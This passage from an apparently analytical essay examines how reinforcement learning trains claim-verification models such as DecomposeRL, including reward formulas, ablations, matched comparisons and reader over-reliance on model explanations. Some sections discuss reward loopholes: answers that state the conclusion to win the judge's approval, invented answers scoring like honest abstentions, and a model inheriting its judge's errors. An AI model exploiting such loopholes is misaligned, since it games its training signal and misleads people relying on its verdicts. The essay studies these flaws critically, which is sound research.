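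Intermediate answers can mislead even when every one comes from a real source. One brief in the dataset covers the claim that the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, has almost 80 percent of its decisions overturned. One answer gives a median reversal rate of about 70 percent for all such courts. Another gives the Ninth Circuit's rate as 2.5 cases per thousand, "by far the highest rate in the country". The two figures evidently measure different things, probably reversals as a share of the few cases the Supreme Court reviews and reversals as a share of all decisions. A reader who compares them directly could easily conclude that the Ninth Circuit is overturned far less often than the other courts, although the quoted phrase contradicts that.

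The study didn't plant wrong answers, so it can't show how often readers would catch one. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. They had 80 crowdworkers check claims using either search results or a language model's explanations, which were not in question-answer form. People were about equally accurate with both and faster with the explanations, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing them one explanation for why the claim was true and another for why it was false reduced this over-reliance. They still did no better than with search results alone, and neither did people who saw both search results and explanations.

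A format that looks rigorous may worsen over-reliance. Pradhan and Goley cite experiments in which meaningless equations made research seem better to non-experts, and irrelevant neuroscience terms made bad explanations more convincing. A numbered list of questions with sourced answers could have a similar effect.

Careful human readers also make mistakes. In the evidence comparison by Eldifrawi and colleagues, three master's students chose the better of two pieces of evidence, then labelled the claim from that piece alone. Across the 100 cases, the students' labels contradicted their chosen evidence 2, 11 and 7 times, respectively.

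To test this directly, researchers could give readers traces like the one for Eastmere, some with an unsupported answer and some without, and record who opens the cited passage and who changes the verdict. They should also include a group that sees only a verdict. People who get no explanation may be more inclined to look for evidence themselves. If so, a trace with a hidden error could leave readers worse off than no trace.

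## Can training make a verifier both accurate and inspectable?

Training can probably make a model that writes questions and answers no less accurate than one that predicts the verdict directly. It is still unknown whether the questions and answers themselves improve accuracy. The main evidence comes from DecomposeRL, a system Roy Dipta and colleagues built after finding that untrained decomposition was usually less accurate than direct prediction. DecomposeRL beats the untrained model it started from, but the paper doesn't compare it with a direct classifier that had the same training.

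### How the training works

DecomposeRL trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, which doesn't require example traces for the model to copy. For each training claim, the model reads the claim and its evidence, then writes eight traces, each with its own questions, answers and verdict. A scoring procedure rates each trace numerically. Training makes the model more likely to write traces like those that scored above the average of the eight, and less likely to write traces like those that scored below it.

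The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) gives the formula for how strongly each trace counts. If $r_i$ is the score of trace $i$, its "advantage" is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of traces, here eight. Suppose two traces score 5 and six score 3. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so the two better traces get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Every word in a trace gets the same advantage, so a good question in a poor trace becomes less likely too.

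If all eight traces score the same, the model learns nothing from the claim. Roy Dipta and colleagues therefore filtered about 155,000 claims from 14 datasets down to 5,464. They kept only claims for which the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck model gave an uncertain prediction, because training on very easy claims helps little, and when MiniCheck confidently disagrees with a label, the label is often wrong. They also dropped claims that needed fewer than two questions and added 464 with long evidence.

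### Seven rewards

A trace's score is the sum of seven rewards:

| Reward | What it measures | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Whether the trace has the required structure | Program |
| Verification | Whether the verdict is right | Program |
| Question count | How close the number of questions is to the number GPT-5-mini wrote for the claim | Program |
| Diversity | How much the questions resemble each other (a penalty) | Text-similarity model |
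| Coverage | Whether a judge can reach the right verdict from the claim and answers alone | Qwen3-32B |
| Necessity | What happens to the judge's verdict when one answer is missing | Qwen3-32B |
| Joint quality | Whether each question is answerable and atomic, and its answer correct | Qwen3-32B |

The question-count reward keeps traces short. If GPT-5-mini wrote two questions, the reward is 1 for a trace with two questions, 0.5 for three, and 0 for four or more.

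For the necessity reward, the judge gives a verdict from all the answers, then another with answer $a_i$ left out. The question's score depends on which of the two verdicts are right:

$$R_{\text{nec}}^{(i)}=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{right with } a_i,\ \text{wrong without it (necessary)}\\ +\tfrac12 & \text{right both times (redundant)}\\ 0 & \text{wrong both times (neutral)}\\ -1 & \text{wrong with } a_i,\ \text{right without it (harmful)}\end{cases}$$

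The trace receives the lowest of these scores, $R_{\text{nec}}=\min_i R_{\text{nec}}^{(i)}$. An average would let several necessary questions hide a harmful one.

The joint reward multiplies three scores for each question and averages the products over the trace:

$$R_{\text{joint}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\text{answerability}_i\times\text{atomicity}_i\times\text{correctness}_i\big)$$

Answerability is 1 if the document fully answers the question and 0 otherwise. Atomicity is the share of five checks that the question passes, such as whether it asks about only one thing and names something specific from the claim. Correctness is 1 if the answer neither contradicts the document nor adds outside facts. The scores are multiplied together, so a well-worded question can't make up for a false answer.

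### Scoring a trace

One of the paper's example claims is that two species, the Tantalus monkey and the Vervet monkey, each live in Ethiopia as well as West Africa. The evidence covers only the Tantalus monkey, and Ethiopia is not among the countries it lists. The trained model asked three questions and correctly answered "refuted". The paper doesn't print the rewards for this trace, but the judge's instructions imply roughly these:

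| Question | Answer | Judge's verdict without it | Necessity | Joint quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the native range of the Tantalus monkey? | Tropical central Africa, including Cameroon and Kenya | Refuted | +½ | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| What about the Vervet monkey? | I don't know | Refuted | +½ | 0 |
| Is Ethiopia in the Tantalus monkey's listed range? | No | Not enough information | +1 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |

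The trace's necessity reward is ½, the lowest of the three question scores, and its joint reward is ⅔. If the judge could infer from the first answer alone that Ethiopia is missing, the third question would also score ½, and the necessity reward would stay the same.

A wrong answer counts as harmful, scoring −1 for necessity, only if the other answers are already enough for the right verdict. The trained model also checked the CoverBench claim that three of the five top-earning golfers were American. It generated questions about how many golfers the table lists, how many are American, and in what order they rank. It answered "three" to the second question, leaving out Davis Love III, and labeled the claim supported with 99.8 percent confidence. With that answer, a judge would reach the wrong verdict. Without it, the judge would have only a list of names and would presumably answer "not enough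 information", which is also wrong, so the miscount would score 0.

### When does "I don't know" earn a reward?

An abstention has no content to check, so the joint reward drops the correctness score and multiplies only answerability and atomicity. Roy Dipta and colleagues write that an honest abstention therefore "earns reward proportional to the question's quality". But under the judge's instructions, a question that the document doesn't answer has an answerability of 0, and so the abstention earns nothing:

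| | Correct answer | Unsupported answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document answers the question | Atomicity score | 0 | Atomicity score |
| The document doesn't answer it | Not possible | 0 | 0 |

The joint reward thus gives credit for abstaining only when the model could have answered. When the evidence doesn't contain the answer, "I don't know" and an invented answer both score 0, and the invented answer may still earn credit elsewhere if it happens to lead to the right verdict. In the paper's main example, an abstention gets full marks, so the judge must have labeled that question answerable. The trained model does abstain, as it does on the Vervet question, but its prompt also tells it to. A simple fix would be to give an abstention the atomicity score when the judge labels the question unanswerable, and 0 otherwise.

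With only two verdicts, the model may also learn to treat missing evidence as contradiction. Another example claim is that George Brown began to lead Canada's Liberal Party on 1 July 1867. The evidence shown states that he reorganised the party in 1857. The model wrote that the document "never mentions" the 1867 date and answered "refuted", which matches the dataset's label. But reorganising a party isn't the same as beginning to lead it, so a careful reader would choose "not enough evidence".

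### What the trained model gained

The table compares the trained model with direct prediction and chain of thought on the same base model, and with MiniCheck, a direct classifier of similar size. Scores are balanced accuracy:

| Method | Average of nine benchmarks | CoverBench | LLM-AggreFact | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction, untrained | 83.7 | 52.5 | 74.9 | 63.7 |
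| Chain of thought, untrained | 83.3 | 59.7 | 77.2 | 68.5 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 80.5 | 54.6 | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| DecomposeRL | 86.3 | 62.5 | 77.0 | 69.8 |
| DecomposeRL with 10 percent of the labels | 84.6 | 60.6 | 78.7 | 69.7 |

DecomposeRL beats direct prediction by 2.6 points on the nine benchmarks. The largest gains are on HoVer (71.0 to 76.4) and Ex-FEVER (82.7 to 87.6). Claims in both benchmarks combine several facts, so good questions ought to help most there. The gain over direct prediction is larger for a smaller version with three billion parameters, from 79.2 to 83.9.

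On the second group, the trained model scores only 1.3 points higher than untrained chain of thought, which scores 68.5, so the reported 6.1-point gain overstates the benefit of training. The 1.3 points come entirely from CoverBench. On LLM-AggreFact, the trained model did slightly worse than untrained chain of thought, even though LLM-AggreFact supplied 1,069 of the training claims, more than any other dataset. The paper nevertheless describes both benchmarks in this group as unseen in training.

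CoverBench has 728 examples, so chance can easily move a score by two points. The Hugging Face page for the released model, *decomposeRL-7b*, lists 60.2 for CoverBench and 84.6 for the nine benchmarks in its summary, although its results table repeats the 86.3. If 60.2 is correct, the released model beats untrained chain of thought on CoverBench by half a point.

The row with 10 percent of the labels suggests the method could work where labelled claims are scarce. For an unlabelled claim, the training drops the verification reward and treats the majority verdict of the eight traces as the right answer for coverage. That works only if the model is usually right already, as it was here. If a model tended to make the same mistake in all eight traces, the training would reinforce it.

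### The missing comparison

The experiment doesn't show that questions and answers caused the gain, because neither the paper nor its appendix includes a direct classifier trained on the same 5,464 claims with the same method. MiniCheck is a direct classifier trained on different data with a different method, and those differences could also explain its lower score on the nine benchmarks.

All nine benchmarks share source datasets with the training claims, so the model could have learned how those datasets assign labels, which a direct classifier could also learn. Putta and colleagues more than doubled a small verdict model's accuracy by fine-tuning it on AVeriTeC, without changing how their system asked questions.

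The paper also doesn't test the untrained model with DecomposeRL's long prompt, which has the model list and classify every part of the claim before asking anything, so some of the gain may come from that prompt. No run keeps only the format and verification rewards, which would show how much the other five rewards add in combination. The most useful comparison would be between three versions of the same model trained on the same claims: one that gives only a verdict, one that reasons freely and then gives a verdict, and one that writes questions and answers.

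If the direct classifier also reached 86.3, DecomposeRL would still be valuable because it would show that a model can write out its checks without losing accuracy. At this size, untrained methods mostly failed to do that.

### ThinknCheck and other matched comparisons

Rao and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind, but with a written rationale instead of questions and answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no label for each of the 30,400 development examples in LLM-AggreFact, and kept the 24,100 examples where its label matched the dataset's. They then trained Gemma 3, a model with one billion parameters, on these examples to write its reasoning before its answer, and called the resulting model ThinknCheck. They trained a second copy of Gemma on the same examples to give only the answer.

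| Version of Gemma 3 | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 55.7 | not reported |
| Untrained, chain of thought | 51.4 | not reported |
| Trained to give only the answer | 57.5 | 21.7 |
| Trained to write a rationale first (ThinknCheck) | 78.1 | 64.7 |

Reasoning hurt the model before training and helped it afterwards, but the version trained to answer without reasoning is suspiciously weak. Training on 24,100 examples raised its score by less than two points over the untrained model, while AlignScore, a direct classifier with about a third as many parameters, scores 70.4. The answer-only version scored 21.7 on SciFact, where guessing would get 50, which suggests a fault in the setup or the model's output rather than a lack of reasoning.

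One possible cause is an imbalance in the training data. The class weights that Rao and colleagues used in a separate experiment imply that about 79 percent of the labels were "yes". A model trained only on answers can do well on such data by nearly always predicting "yes", which gives a balanced accuracy close to 50. Training with equal numbers of both labels would make the comparison fairer and would probably shrink the gap to much less than 20.6 points.

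ThinknCheck did best when its reasoning was of medium length. It tended to accept claims that merely shared words with the document when its rationales were very short, and to reject supported claims when they were very long. Length may not be the cause, because harder claims need longer reasoning.

Reinforcement learning didn't help at this size. When rewarded only for format and accuracy, the untrained model fell to 52.6, and one already trained to write rationales reached only 74.2. The second model had drifted towards outputting "yes" whenever the claim reused the document's phrases. DecomposeRL's extra rewards might discourage that shortcut, but its larger base model and longer training could also explain its better performance.

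Studies of other tasks point in both directions:

- *SCI-Verifier* (2025) compared models trained with and without reasoning on the same data, and reasoning won. The task was to check answers to science questions.
- In *CoVerRL* (2026), a small model that checked maths solutions without extended reasoning soon wrote almost nothing but "correct" or "wrong", and was less accurate.
- *VeriLogic* (2026) tested models on logic and inference without letting them write any reasoning. Ordinary GRPO training still raised their average from 69.0 to 72.4, so training can improve the direct answer itself.

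Checking a maths solution means working through its steps, so it is a poor guide to comparing a claim with a passage. The inference tasks in *VeriLogic* are closer to fact-checking, and they suggest a simple test, which is to ask the trained DecomposeRL model for a verdict without having it generate questions first. If it still scored near 86, the training would have improved its judgment and the written trace would add little accuracy.

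Yu and colleagues' results are another reason to run that test. On their puzzles, written reasoning reliably became more important to the answer only when training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. With smaller gains, it tended to become less important. DecomposeRL's gains are far below 50 points, so its reasoning may also have become less important, though its extra rewards for the reasoning may have prevented this.

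### Which rewards mattered?

DecomposeRL's own experiments removed one reward at a time and trained the model again:

| Reward removed | Average of nine benchmarks | CoverBench | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 62.5 | 77.0 |
| Necessity | 86.2 | 53.9 | 76.1 |
| Coverage | 86.2 | 57.1 | 74.6 |
| Diversity | 85.7 | 58.2 | 74.9 |
| Joint quality | 85.6 | 61.5 | 74.0 |
| Question count | 86.2 | 60.9 | 75.3 |

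Removing the necessity reward lowered the score by 4.8 points on the second group and 0.1 on the first. Roy Dipta and colleagues conclude that the reward matters most for unfamiliar claims, because it stops the model from asking plausible questions that miss the decisive evidence. The explanation is reasonable, but nearly all of the drop is on CoverBench, and each row reports a single training run.

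CoverBench scores also changed considerably when the rewards stayed in place. As the share of labelled claims fell from 100 to 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent, the score went from 62.5 to 54.4, 54.3, 58.1 and 60.6. The paper attributes the dip to a conflict between the labelled and unlabelled rewards, but it could also reflect run-to-run variation of several points on this benchmark. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeated runs, which the authors considered too expensive.

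The experiments include twelve variants of the seven-billion-parameter model besides the main version. All twelve score below the main version on CoverBench, and eight score below untrained chain of thought. On the nine benchmarks, all twelve beat direct prediction, scoring between 84.6 and 86.2. The gain on familiar kinds of claim therefore appears consistent. But since removing any one of the five rewards barely changed that gain, it could come largely from practice at giving the right verdict.

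### A model as the judge

Three of the rewards depend on Qwen3-32B as a judge, so DecomposeRL learns to write traces that Qwen3-32B scores highly. If the judge infers more from a passage than it supports, the trained model can learn to make the same error and retain it after training, when the judge is no longer used.

The coverage and necessity rewards also have a loophole. The judge sees only the claim and the answers, but an answer can state the conclusion. In the monkey trace, the full third answer ends with the remark that "the claim already fails on the Tantalus side". The judge could reach a verdict from that remark almost without using the facts. The rewards would be safer if a program removed such remarks before the judge saw the answers.

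Necessity tests whether the judge's verdict changes when an answer is missing, not whether DecomposeRL's own verdict changes, so it doesn't directly measure faithfulness either. It encourages traces from which another reader could reach the verdict. In retrieval-based question answering, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) rewarded faithful reasoning more directly and improved both faithfulness and the final answers, so the two goals can be compatible.

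The paper tests replacing Qwen as the judge with eight small classifiers trained on its earlier decisions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points on the nine benchmarks, 1.5 on CoverBench and 0.6 on LLM-AggreFact, while computing time fell from 240 GPU-hours to 48. These results are weak evidence about Qwen's mistakes, because the classifiers learned from its decisions. Human ratings of a random sample of traces would be better evidence, but the paper reports none.

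A trace can still be useful without a perfect judge. In the example on the Hugging Face page, the claim is that Kevin Nicholson made over $1 million advising companies that shut Wisconsin plants. The model's trace includes a finding that the evidence didn't tie the money to those companies, and a statement that the document "explicitly rates the claim Mostly False, so the overall claim is refuted". The supplied evidence contained the fact-checker's rating, which helps explain the near-perfect scores on ClaimDecomp. A direct classifier would have given the same verdict without showing that it might have copied the answer.

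### Training a model to split claims

Two other systems apply reinforcement learning to sub-claim decomposition. They train only the part that splits the claim and leave the verifier unchanged.

Lu and colleagues trained a very small network, with 4.73 million parameters, to decide whether a larger model should split a statement in two or leave it alone. The network then decides again for each new statement. It doesn't need correct labels, because its reward is the change in the verifier's confidence:

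$$r=\text{average confidence in the parts}-\text{confidence in the whole},$$

where confidence is the absolute difference between the probabilities of "true" and "false". Confidence rose by 0.07 on average, and accuracy by 0.12 on longer statements written by PerplexityAI, a search-based chatbot.

Confidence predicted accuracy poorly on ChatGPT's statements. When each statement contained four facts and the verifier used retrieved passages, the learned policy had the highest confidence, 0.644, but its accuracy was only 0.652, compared with 0.809 to 0.887 for four fixed ways of splitting statements. Some of the fixed methods have identical accuracies, 0.835 on ChatGPT and 0.392 on PerplexityAI, as they would if they rejected every statement. If they did, most of the ChatGPT statements were unsupported and most of the PerplexityAI ones were supported. A policy that simply accepted more statements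 would then be more accurate on PerplexityAI and less accurate on ChatGPT, which matches the results.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* later tested the same method on long BingChat answers, and the results support this reading. The method accepted 94 percent of the supported answers but rejected only 8 percent of the unsupported ones.

*Distill and Align* trains the model that writes the statements. A Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters first learned from 13,700 examples by a version with 405 billion. It then went through GRPO with three rewards: one for format, one for how well the resulting statements help the verifier, and one from a judge model's quality checklist. If $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities that the statements are supported, and $\ell$ is 1 for a supported sentence and 0 otherwise, the verifier reward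 is

$$r_{\text{ver}}=1-(\bar p-\ell)^2.$$

Unlike Lu and colleagues' reward, this one penalises confident mistakes. The trained model reached an average macro-F1 of 71.75 over six test settings, against 69.17 for the same model with only a prompt and 71.07 for the 405-billion-parameter model with that prompt. The gain varied by dataset:

| Training | PerplexityAI, macro-F1 | FELM, macro-F1 | Statements per FELM answer |
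|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 67.46 | 68.57 | 5.05 |
| Format and verifier rewards only | 72.71 | 64.94 | 3.40 |
| Teacher's examples only | 71.55 | 66.39 | 5.01 |
| Teacher's examples and all three rewards | 73.15 | 67.23 | 5.22 |

With only the format and verifier rewards, the model learned to split text less, which suited the kind of text it had trained on but hurt its performance on FELM. The checklist restored some of the detail, but the full method still did slightly worse on FELM than the prompt alone. Unlike DecomposeRL, this study included human ratings. Three of its authors, who didn't know which method had produced each split, rated the trained model highly for clarity, completeness and lack of repetition.

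Neither study compares its trained splitter with a verifier that reads the claim whole. Hu and colleagues tested a MiniCheck verifier on whole answers in a similar setup. It reached a balanced accuracy of 56.8 on FELM and 52.2 on BingChat, compared with 56.4 and 55.5 for *Distill and Align*. If the setups are close enough to compare, using a trained splitter was no more accurate than not splitting on FELM, but about three points more accurate on BingChat, where the answers are much longer.

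### Training the search as well

DecomposeRL works from a document chosen in advance, but training can also reward a model for finding evidence. *DeLIVeR* (2026) uses GRPO to train only the question writer, which queries a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the links between them). It compares several sets of questions for the same claim and rewards those that lead to better evidence and verdicts. *Veri-R1* (2026) trains a model while it uses a search system, and reports that this doubled the model's evidence score and raised joint accuracy by up to 30 percent.

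Such training could improve retrieval, since questions from untrained models often fail to retrieve the decisive document. To tell whether a gain came from searching or judging, researchers would still have to compare the system with a direct verdict model that reads the same passages, and that model would also need equal training.
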